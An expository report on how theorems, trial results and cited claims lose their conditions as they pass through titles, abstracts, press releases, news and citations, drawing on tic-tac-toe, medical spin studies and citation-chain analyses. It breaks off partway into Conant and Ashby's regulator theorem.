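# How paper titles, abstracts and secondhand summaries turn formal results into slogans

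## What a theorem states and what a retelling can lose

A theorem is a statement proved from explicitly stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, researchers have proved theorems about how agents behave when they maximise a reward, what no program can compute, and what a language model will get wrong. Few people read the proofs. Most learn the result from one short sentence in a title, news story or forum post, and that sentence usually leaves out the conditions.

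In this report, a *formal result* is a theorem, or an argument from numbered assumptions, whose terms are all defined. A *slogan* is a short general sentence that people repeat as what a result proved, leaving out the conditions. *Drift* is the difference between what somebody proved and what a later text presents as proved. Some slogans make AI sound more dangerous than the theorem does, and others make it sound more limited. To spot drift, a reader needs a rough idea of the parts of a theorem, but no mathematics beyond counting.

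### The parts of a theorem

Here is a theorem about noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe):

> In every game of noughts and crosses, if both players play perfectly, the game ends in a draw.

A theorem has *defined terms*. "Noughts and crosses" means that two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, X first and then O, until somebody has three in a row or the grid is full. A "draw" is a full grid with no three in a row. "Play perfectly" needs a more careful definition. A player plays perfectly if every move keeps the best result the player can still force, whatever the opponent does next.

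The theorem's *hypothesis*, the condition that must hold for the conclusion to follow, is that both players play perfectly. (Mathematicians also use the word for a famous conjecture, as in "the Riemann hypothesis".) The *quantifier* is the word or phrase that fixes how many cases the claim covers. Here it is "every", and elsewhere it may be "all", "some", "most" or "no single". The *conclusion* is that the game ends in a draw.

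The proof for tic-tac-toe works backwards. We label each finished grid with its result, then label each grid one move from the end with the best result the player to move can reach, and continue back to the empty grid. Only 765 positions are essentially different, so a short program can label them all quickly, and it labels the empty grid a draw.

A theorem's definitions matter as much as its "if". Williams College's *TICTACTOEPROBLEM*, a program that plays out every possible game, showed that the first player always wins on a two-by-two grid with two in a row to win, because any two squares make a line. On a three-by-three-by-three cube, the first player can win easily by starting in the centre. MathWorld's *Tic Tac Toe* accordingly limits its version of the theorem to "the usual 3×3 board".

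### The same game without perfect play

Without the hypothesis that both players play perfectly, the theorem becomes "Noughts and crosses ends in a draw." This version is shorter and catchier, and anyone who has played the game as an adult will agree with it.

If both tic-tac-toe players mark free squares at random, though, the chance of a draw is 8/63, or 12.7%. The *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018), a brain-teaser from the US National Security Agency, gives the calculation. If we number the squares 1 to 9 and imagine the players filling the grid even after somebody has won, each ordering of the nine numbers describes one random game. There are 9! = 362,880 orderings, all equally likely. A draw needs five Xs, four Os and no line, and only 16 full grids qualify. The players can arrive at each of them in 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways, so 16 × 2,880 = 46,080 of the orderings are draws.

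The Williams College program reached the same fraction by brute force and counted the wins as well:

| Both players move at random | Share of games |
|---|---|
| X (first player) wins | 58.5% |
| O (second player) wins | 28.8% |
| Draw | 12.7% |

Someone who believes the slogan and watches two players move at random will be wrong about seven games in eight. The theorem is still true, because it covers only games in which both players play perfectly. The slogan also fails when only X plays perfectly, since X will never lose but will beat a careless O in many games.

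### Five kinds of drift

The retelling of the noughts-and-crosses theorem has a **dropped hypothesis**. The missing words can be few and dull. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) states the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, "other than the trivial zeroes at negative even integers", have real part ½. Without the clause about trivial zeros, the claim is false, and the first counterexample is the zero at −2.

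**Changing a quantifier** can make a true statement false even when every other word stays the same. In noughts and crosses, O has a safe reply to every opening move by X, but no single square is a safe reply to all of them. If X opens in a corner, O must take the centre or lose against good play. If X opens in the centre, that square is taken and O must take a corner. If X opens on an edge, O has four safe replies, including the centre. Somebody who turns "no single reply works against all openings" into "no reply works against any opening" is wrongly claiming that O always loses against good play. The same mistake turns "no single method works for all cases" into "no method works for any case". Impossibility proofs in computer science very often establish only the weaker claim, that no one program gives the right answer for every input.

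Readers of a retelling may also take a **defined term in its everyday sense**. By the definition above, all nine opening moves are equally perfect, since X can force a draw from each and a win from none. In ordinary speech, a perfect player would surely pick the corner, where seven of O's eight possible replies lose, over the centre or an edge, where only four do. The proof's definition of "perfect" does not include setting traps for weak opponents. The *formalization gap* is this difference between a term's meaning in a proof and its everyday meaning. Similarly, MathWorld calls noughts and crosses a "futile game", meaning only that a draw is always available. "Optimal", in theorems about AI agents, is another defined term that can be misread this way.

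Computer-checked proofs have made mathematicians unusually careful about a similar gap, between a formal statement and the sentence it is supposed to capture. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check every step, but it cannot check whether the theorem's statement means what people take it to mean. When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers checked the proof itself.

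A written proof and its Lean counterpart can also differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem still holds by the argument Lean checked. But the mismatch undercuts the separate claim that a computer has checked the argument in the paper.

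**Mistaking a mathematical model for the world** is harder to catch, because a retelling may still use every word in its proper meaning. The players in the theorem never get bored, misread the grid or lose on purpose. The 8/63 figure, about 12.7%, also comes from a model, in which players are equally likely to choose any free square. Most real beginners will instead complete a line of three when they notice one. So 8/63 is exact for random players but a poor forecast for a classroom of six-year-olds. Predicting their results would require evidence about how six-year-olds play, which the proof doesn't provide.

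The last kind is **"not proved possible" read as "proved impossible"**. Qubic is noughts and crosses on a 4×4×4 cube, with four in a row to win. In 1980 Oren Patashnik proved that the first player can force a win. Without such a proof, it would have been accurate to report that "nobody has proved that the first player can force a win". The statement "the first player cannot force a win" sounds similar but is false.

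An impossibility proof rules out every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of, which a record of failed attempts cannot do. For example, the second player, O, can never have a strategy that always wins at Qubic, or at any k-in-a-row game on a flat board. Suppose O had one. X could then make any first move, pretend to be the second player, and follow O's strategy from there. If the strategy calls for a square that X already holds, X marks another empty square instead, and the extra mark never hurts. X would be certain to win as well. Both players can't win, so O has no such strategy.

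### Sentences with no quantifier

Slogans tend to be *generic sentences*, which are general statements with no quantifier, such as "language models hallucinate" or "noughts and crosses ends in a draw". Callanan, a developmental psychologist, contrasted "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do" (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). Callanan and three colleagues reviewed nearly 1,150 psychology articles and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries.

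A generic sentence doesn't cover a fixed proportion of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. "Books are paperbacks" is false, while "books are usually paperbacks" is true. So a generic isn't shorthand for "most", "all" or "some".

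Linguists commonly split a general sentence into a quantifier, a *restrictor* (which cases the sentence covers) and a *scope* (what holds of them). These correspond closely to a theorem's quantifier, hypothesis and conclusion. In a generic sentence, an unspoken operator replaces the quantifier. Linguists write it as *Gen* and still argue about what it means. Wilson (2020), in *Constraints on generality*, holds that generics by definition contain no reference to the conditions under which they are true. That seems a little too strong, since "Perfect players draw at noughts and crosses" is generic and its subject includes the hypothesis. But the condition and the quantifier can easily be lost together when the subject is a bare phrase like "noughts and crosses", which includes neither.

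People accept generics on little evidence and then infer a great deal from them. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments by Cimpian and colleagues with an invented animal, the lorch. Participants often judged "Lorches have purple feathers" true when fewer than half of lorches had them. When participants were given that sentence and asked how many lorches have purple feathers, they put the share at over 90%. "Most lorches have purple feathers" produced no such mismatch. A writer can therefore defend a generic by citing a minority of cases, even though readers will take it to be true of nearly all.

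Studies disagree on whether putting a generic claim in the past tense makes readers apply it less broadly. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 real health headlines, each in one of three versions, and asked what percentage of the people described would benefit. The average answer was 54% for the original generic ("X helps teens"), 50% with "some" added, and 55% in the past tense ("X helped teens"), which was no different from the original. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how broadly findings from psychology and medicine apply. The past tense lowered these ratings by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. They suspect their result differs from earlier work because their sample included experts as well as laypeople, and psychologists did react to the past tense more strongly than laypeople.

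These effects are modest. Adding the word "some" helped by four percentage points, and neither experiment had participants read about a theorem. The results do suggest that writers who want readers to notice a limit should state it explicitly, since readers may miss a change of tense.

### Links, and when a shorter version is faithful

A *link* is one step in the chain of retelling: a title, an abstract, a press release, a news story, a post or a citation. Each link has its own writer, readers and length limit, and the writer may be working from the previous link without having opened the proof. A condition that falls out at the abstract then has no obvious way back in. (Medical researchers have counted losses of this sort for years under the name *spin*.)

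A short version of a theorem can omit the proof, the notation and most of the definitions and still be *faithful*, meaning that a reader would not take it to cover cases that the theorem leaves out. "Perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses" is faithful in eight words. In a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the adjective "nontrivial" is enough to exclude exactly the zeros that would make the statement false.

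Hedging doesn't reliably help. "Noughts and crosses *usually* ends in a draw" sounds more careful than the slogan without "usually", but it still omits the hypothesis that both players play perfectly. It also adds a claim about frequency that nobody proved and that is false when both players move at random.

Whether a shorthand misleads depends on who reads it. "Noughts and crosses is a draw" is good shorthand among people who study games, because they supply "with perfect play" without thinking. Similarly, Peters and colleagues found that psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted findings in psychology and biomedicine as applying less broadly than laypeople did, while experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than holding an advanced degree. So a title that is accurate for specialists can mislead lay readers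 when a headline repeats it word for word.

Readers can draw the wrong inference even when every sentence in the chain is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, warned readers to run some tests before taking such AI-generated code as proof of a paper's theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the post on Mastodon as saying that 290 of the theorems came with code, and that in around 38 of those cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers covers Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture and had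 only supplied it to go with the paper.

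## Clinical trials: how often abstracts, press releases and news overstate

For well over a decade, medical researchers have counted how often papers overstate their results and tracked the overstatement into press releases and news stories. Most of this work concerns randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. A trial's *primary outcome* is the main measure used to compare the groups, such as how many patients are alive after five years. The result is *statistically non-significant* if chance could easily explain the difference between the groups on that measure. By the usual convention, this means that a difference at least that large would occur 5% of the time or more if the treatment had no effect.

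Trials whose main test did not show a benefit are useful for studying overstatement, because there is little doubt that the abstract should report that result. *Spin* is reporting that makes a result look stronger or more favourable than the data allow, whether or not the writer meant it to.

### Spin in the paper itself

Isabelle Boutron, a clinical epidemiologist in Paris, and three colleagues developed a way of coding spin that later studies adapted. For *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010), they went through 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and a non-significant result on it. Two readers then searched each section of these reports for spin.

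| Part of the paper | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract: results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text: results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text: discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 (50%) |

The abstracts' conclusions, probably the most widely read sentences after the title, overstated results most often. In 17 of the 72 reports, they discussed only how effective the treatment was. Abstracts also did slightly worse than the matching parts of the main text, but the difference was six papers in each comparison, which is too small to mean much in a sample of 72.

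Writers can spin a trial's results without writing a false sentence. They can report that patients on the new drug improved during the trial and leave out that patients on the placebo improved about as much. They can lead with a subgroup, such as women over 60, in which the drug seemed to work. They can also turn "we found no significant difference between the new drug and the old one" into "the new drug works as well as the old one". A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so this is similar to reading "not proved possible" as "proved impossible".

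Later counts, each within one specialty, fall both above and below Boutron's 58%. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%), and *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* in 53 of 93 (57%). *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found it in 31 of 59 articles (53%). The lowest share, 25 of 71 trials (35%), comes from *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, on a cancer of the bone marrow. Spin in those trials was usually positive wording, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". These percentages can't be used to rank specialties, because some coders searched only the abstract and others the whole article.

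These figures also can't be read as rates for medicine in general. Boutron and the dental, cardiovascular and obstetric counts included only trials whose main result was not statistically significant, where authors have the most to gain by emphasizing other, more favorable results. The slogan "More than half of medical abstracts contain spin" would leave out that condition.

### From the abstract to the news

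*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) tracked spin from journal abstracts to press releases and news stories. It examined 70 press releases about trials, collected over four months from the science press release website EurekAlert!, along with the matching journal articles and news stories on 41 of the trials. The sample was broader than Boutron's, since every primary outcome was significant in about half of the trials. Even so, 28 of the 70 abstracts (40%) had spin in their conclusions, as did 33 of the press releases (47%).

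Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for studies whose abstract conclusions had spin, but in only 7 of the 42 other releases. Small trials and trials in specialised journals also tended to get releases with spin, but when Yavchitz and colleagues analysed all these factors together, only spin in the abstract still predicted spin in the release. In that analysis, a release was 5.6 times as likely to have spin if the abstract had it, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2.8 to 11. Releases by press officers had spin about as often as other releases, 48% against 47%.

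The news followed the same track. Of the 41 trials with coverage, 17 had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of those the same spin appeared in both the release and the news story. Among the 24 trials with clean abstracts, three picked up spin at the press release, and the news repeated it. (The paper also puts the share of news stories with spin after a clean abstract at 5%. That can't be right on these counts, since three out of 24 is already 12.5%.)

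Yavchitz and colleagues also tested whether spin changes the message readers take away or only the tone. Separate pairs of assessors read either the full article or the press release and judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the articles rated 38 of the 70 treatments as beneficial, while those who read the releases rated 55 as beneficial. The release led to a more favorable verdict than the article in 19 cases and a less favorable one in three.

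Petroc Sumner, Christopher Chambers and their colleagues at Cardiff University studied a wider range of health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths et al., 2014), they compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original papers. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's own, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations.

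They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. Saying that drinking wine is "associated with" cancer ranks below saying that it "might" raise the risk, and saying outright that it raises the risk ranks at the top. They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the strongest claim in the paper's abstract or discussion.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis at Cardiff with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every item independently.

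| Exaggeration | Releases from | Share of releases that exaggerate | News that exaggerates when the release does | News that exaggerates when the release does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
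| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result for causal claims was almost unchanged. Journalists add some exaggeration of their own. Sumner's sample had 261 news stories about correlational research, and the rates in the table imply that roughly 75 of them exaggerated after a press release that exaggerated, and roughly 30 after one that did not.

For claims about people based on animal research, the link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news also held, but the exaggeration became rarer. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the decline came from a 2014 agreement in which British institutions promised to be open about animal research in their press releases. Researchers and press officers had told Bratton and colleagues that one reason for not mentioning the animals was to avoid drawing attention to animal laboratories. If that is right, a fair amount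 of what the coders marked as exaggeration was not meant to hype the research.

The result for advice did not replicate, which Bratton and colleagues attribute to their definition of exaggeration. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of some disease, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't eat too much of it. Under their definition, that advice counts as exaggerated because the paper doesn't contain it. FORRT's *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". That label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the finding on causal claims replicated very well.

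This does not prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might independently make the same mistake about a paper on wine and cancer. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this but say other evidence suggests that press releases are the main source of science news.

It is less clear whether exaggeration gets press releases more news coverage. Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often exaggerated and non-exaggerated releases got into the news. Bratton and colleagues found the same and concluded that there "appears to be no benefit" in coverage, which seems too strong. In all six comparisons across the two studies, exaggerated releases did slightly better, by 1 to 12 percentage points. None of these differences is significant, but the confidence intervals include gains of 20 points or more. A Dutch study by Schat and colleagues,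 which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up, with an interval that just excludes no effect (1.02 to 2.04). The Dutch team's independence from Cardiff adds some weight to this result, because two groups, in Paris and Cardiff, did most of the research in this field. It is fair to say that the Sumner and Bratton studies did not show a benefit, but claiming they showed there is none would be the same mistake that the Paris coders mark as spin in drug trials.

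Overstatement is normal by the time a result reaches ordinary news readers. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, examined 130 stories from the health section of Google News and found spin in the text of 88% and in the headlines of 45%. Their broad definition covered 18 types of spin, including failure to mention side effects, so their figures aren't comparable with Yavchitz's. They did not trace where the spin began.

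One of their examples is the headline "Vitamin D boosts strength of children". The study found that vitamin D levels in pregnant women were correlated with their children's muscle strength at age four. The headline turns this correlation into a cause and omits that the vitamin D was measured in the mothers. It is also a generic sentence that doesn't specify how many children or which ones. Readers would have had trouble checking, because 78% of the stories gave neither a full reference nor a link to the paper.

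### What spin does to readers

Overstatement would matter less if readers recognized it, but for a long time hardly anyone checked whether they did. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of 35 reports, found only two that examined readers' interpretation, and only one of those was an experiment.

Boutron's group reported that experiment in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). The researchers took published abstracts of cancer trials that had non-significant primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, either original or rewritten. All of the clinicians had published trials, run trials or reviewed grant applications.

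Clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the version with spin gave an average rating of 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the others. The difference of 0.71 is small and has a wide confidence interval, from 0.07 to 1.35. But the clinicians who read spin also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. They may have partly noticed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the drug.

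The group averages come from *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news item for cancer specialists in The ASCO Post. The researchers removed spin from published abstracts, but the item reports that they rewrote abstracts to add it. This error makes the finding look weaker, because an effect of spin invented for an experiment would tell us little about the abstracts clinicians read.

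Patients reacted more strongly to spin. For *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) worked with Inspire, an online community of patients and their carers. In each trial, 300 participants read one story apiece, either one of ten real news stories with spin or a version rewritten without it. They again judged how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

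| News stories about | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

When stories contained spin, readers rated treatments tested only in animals or the laboratory slightly higher than treatments that had reached large randomised trials. This suggests they responded to the tone of the story and hardly at all to the type of study.

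These differences are probably larger than those an ordinary health story would produce. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers chose the one with the most spin. The rewritten versions also added warnings, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing spin from the effect of adding a caution. The participants were also an unusual group. Boutron and colleagues emailed 80,763 people to get 900 usable answers, and more than 80% of those who took part were women, most of them over 50.

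### Changing the press release before it goes out

If exaggeration passes from press releases to news, correcting the releases should correct the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent the Cardiff team their health-related releases just before publication, and the team randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four treatments.

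The researchers suggested rewording the headline and main claims of some press releases to suit the evidence, with "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and direct causal wording for experiments. For other releases, they suggested adding a sentence stating what the study design could show, such as a warning that an observational study can't establish that wine caused the extra cancers. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a synonym change that didn't affect the meaning, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept or refuse the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 resulting news items.

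Effects were weak when press releases were compared by their randomly assigned groups. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested rewording, and in 52% when they had not. Almost all of that gain came from releases with suggestions for both rewording and a caveat about cause, at 62%, while rewording alone did no better than the control. For the main claims in the body of the story, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference well within chance. Caveats about cause appeared in 15% of news items with the suggestion and 10% without, which was also not a significant difference.

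The press offices had already improved, and many draft releases were cautious before the researchers suggested any changes. Press officers also rejected about 40% of the suggested changes to main claims and 59% of those to headlines. As a result, the groups ended up with similar releases. Among releases on observational studies, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious with the intervention and 82% without.

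Adams and colleagues also sorted the releases by what they contained when journalists received them, regardless of their original group, and the differences became large. News headlines fit the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. An explicit statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one, and in under 1% when it didn't.

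Sorting by final content undoes the randomisation, so the figures are correlations again, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Careful press offices may also attract careful journalists. But the contrast between 20% and under 1% is hard to explain without journalists taking the caveat from the release. The figures suggest that journalists usually drop a release's caveat and almost never add one that it lacks.

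The trial did not detect any loss of news coverage from more cautious wording. With and without the rewording intervention, 55% of releases reached the news. Releases with caveats were covered more often than those without, 66% against 52%, but that comparison is also not between the randomized groups, and press officers may feel freer to add caveats to a story they expect to be covered anyway.

*Causal claims about correlations reduced in press releases following academic study*, by Bratton, Adams and colleagues on the Cardiff team, reports a decline in such claims. One possible reason is that press officers knew somebody was counting. The title's "following" is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean "because of" and so read the title itself as a causal claim about a correlation.

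### Doing the same for theorems

Part of Yavchitz's study would be easier to repeat with theorems than with trials. Coders of medical spin must judge whether words like "encouraging" fit the numbers, and they often disagree. On the kappa scale, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect, Yavchitz's two coders averaged 0.56 and Haneef's reached 0.65. Sumner's coders, who mostly placed sentences on a fixed scale, reached 0.88. Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement, and a theorem allows very narrow ones. A coder can list the theorem's hypotheses and quantifier, then check which appear in the abstract, the press release and the news story. For example, two coders reading "Noughts and crosses ends in a draw" would quickly agree that it omits the condition of perfect play.

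A theorem also provides a better baseline for measuring exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with the paper's own wording, but warned that many papers themselves overstate. If a newspaper repeats an abstract's overstatement word for word, their method records no exaggeration. Yavchitz's method detects spin in the abstract, but it relies on the coders' reading of the data. With a theorem, coders can check the abstract, like any other retelling, against the formal statement a few pages later.

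The tick list works for dropped hypotheses and changed quantifiers, but it works badly for the formalization gap, because a retelling can keep the word "optimal" and still mislead everybody who doesn't know the definition. A coder without the mathematics may also miss hypotheses that are stated in definitions or in a sentence near the start that covers the whole paper. Some omissions do no harm, because the theorem is true without the condition or because every reader will assume it. Coders would have to judge which omissions matter, and Yavchitz's coders disagreed on judgements of this kind.

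Coders can also mark distinctions that readers don't notice. Bratton and colleagues summarise earlier work by Adams and colleagues, which found that people do not consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with", although Sumner's scale ranks all three separately. When the Cardiff team stopped counting switches between those phrases as exaggeration, the exaggeration rates fell, but the link between exaggeration in releases and in news remained. None of these reader experiments used a theorem, so a count of missing hypotheses would need a similar check on readers.

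The definition of spin would also have to change. In medicine it usually means overstating a treatment's benefit, so coders look only for that. A slogan about AI can overstate a danger or a limitation, and coders who looked for only one of these would get a biased count.

The percentages from medicine shouldn't be applied to papers that prove theorems. Boutron's 58% describes papers on trials whose main test had failed. A paper with a correct proof has no such failure to hide, and the temptation is instead to make a narrow result sound broad. Titles were the least affected part of Boutron's papers, but they might well overstate more in theoretical work, because a trial's title often just names the treatment and the design, while a theorist can put the conclusion in the title and leave the conditions for later. Many theorems also never get a press release and reach the public through forum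 posts or citations, which none of these studies followed.

The finding most likely to carry over to formal results is that reporters rarely restore a missing caveat. In Adams's trial, almost no reporters did so unprompted, although any health reporter could easily have checked whether a study was observational and added a stock sentence about correlation. Restoring a theorem's missing hypothesis is harder, because a reporter would have to read the proof or call someone who had.

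## Citation chains: a protein hypothesis in medicine and a 1970 theorem about regulators

Most research claims spread through citations, without a press release. An author cites an earlier paper to support a claim, and later authors cite either paper. After a few rounds, the claim may rest on a source that hardly anyone has gone back to read. Medical researchers have mapped a few of these chains in detail, and their maps help trace how the title of a theorem about control systems became much better known than its proof.

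### How "may" became "does" in a muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists came to believe that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, traced how the belief spread. He looked only at what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support, and ran no experiments to test whether the belief is true.

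Greenberg began with 766 papers from PubMed, an index of medical research, that might mention amyloid-related molecules and muscle disease. Of these, 302 dealt with amyloid in inclusion body myositis, and 242 discussed the molecules in the claim. He copied out every statement of the claim along with its citations. He counted 675 citations and classed 636 as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A second researcher checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

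Ten of the papers contained laboratory data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Rivalry between laboratories can't fully explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. Authors left out the critical data, and no later paper argued against them.

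*Amplification* is Greenberg's term for citing papers that contain no data on the claim, which makes support seem to grow without new evidence. He measured it by counting citation paths, the chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Four review articles by a single research group lay on 95% of all the paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. This shows that a mistake in those reviews would spread furthest, but not that 95% of authors relied on them, because path counts grow by multiplication. For example, a review that cites five papers and is cited by ten others creates fifty two-step paths.

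Greenberg uses the term *invention* for several ways in which citation alone creates a fact. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage, though no new experiment had settled the order. He calls this *citation transmutation*. In total, 27 papers made some version of the claim about timing, backed by 37 citations, nine of which led to papers that did not discuss timing. Authors also cited data that suggested the opposite of what they claimed. Three papers cited one laboratory's work as confirmation, although the laboratory had found no amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

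Greenberg studied one belief about one disease, so his percentages don't measure how often citation goes wrong elsewhere. He also had to judge whether each citation was supportive, and other readers might have classed some differently.

### A letter about hospital patients

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They had checked their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", omits that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction.

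Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 publications that cited the 1980 letter. Other letters in the journal from about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Dropping this hypothesis was serious because doctors were increasingly prescribing opioids for long-term use at home. Some publications went further, including one, quoted by CBS News, that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

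Researchers disagree about how much harm these citations did. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring prescribers, and David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter's role is hard to overstate. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, consider it unlikely that the letter on its own had a profound effect on medical care. Citation counts can't settle the disagreement because they don't show why doctors prescribed opioids.

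*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives a broader estimate of how often medical authors misreport their sources. It pools 46 studies that checked 32,074 quotations against the works cited, where a "quotation" is any claim with a reference, whether or not it uses the source's words. An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% of all quotations had major errors, meaning that the source seriously fails to support the claim. The individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

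Quotation accuracy has not improved since the 1980s, although the published error rates can suggest otherwise. Baethge and Jergas reported a total error rate of 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), but many of the studies they reviewed counted references rather than quotations, and authors often cite a reference more than once. Their 2025 analysis estimates the number of quotations in those studies, which lowers the error rate. When they recalculated the rate for the older studies in the same way, they got 17.0%.

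If each citation had an independent 8% chance of a major error, a chain of five would have a 34% chance of containing at least one. Greenberg's network suggests that errors aren't independent, since an error in one widely cited review can reach most of the papers downstream.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

A paper's title can change a theorem's claim into a slogan before anyone else cites it. One example is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant, an engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals). The paper is often cited in work on minds and AI.

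Conant and Ashby (1970) begin with a system whose state, S, can vary. A regulator responds with an action, R, and the state and action together determine an outcome, Z. In one of their examples, S includes the positions of aircraft around an airport and R is what happens in the control tower. The theorem takes as given the possible states and actions, the outcome that each pair produces, and how often each state occurs. A regulator is just a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

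A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

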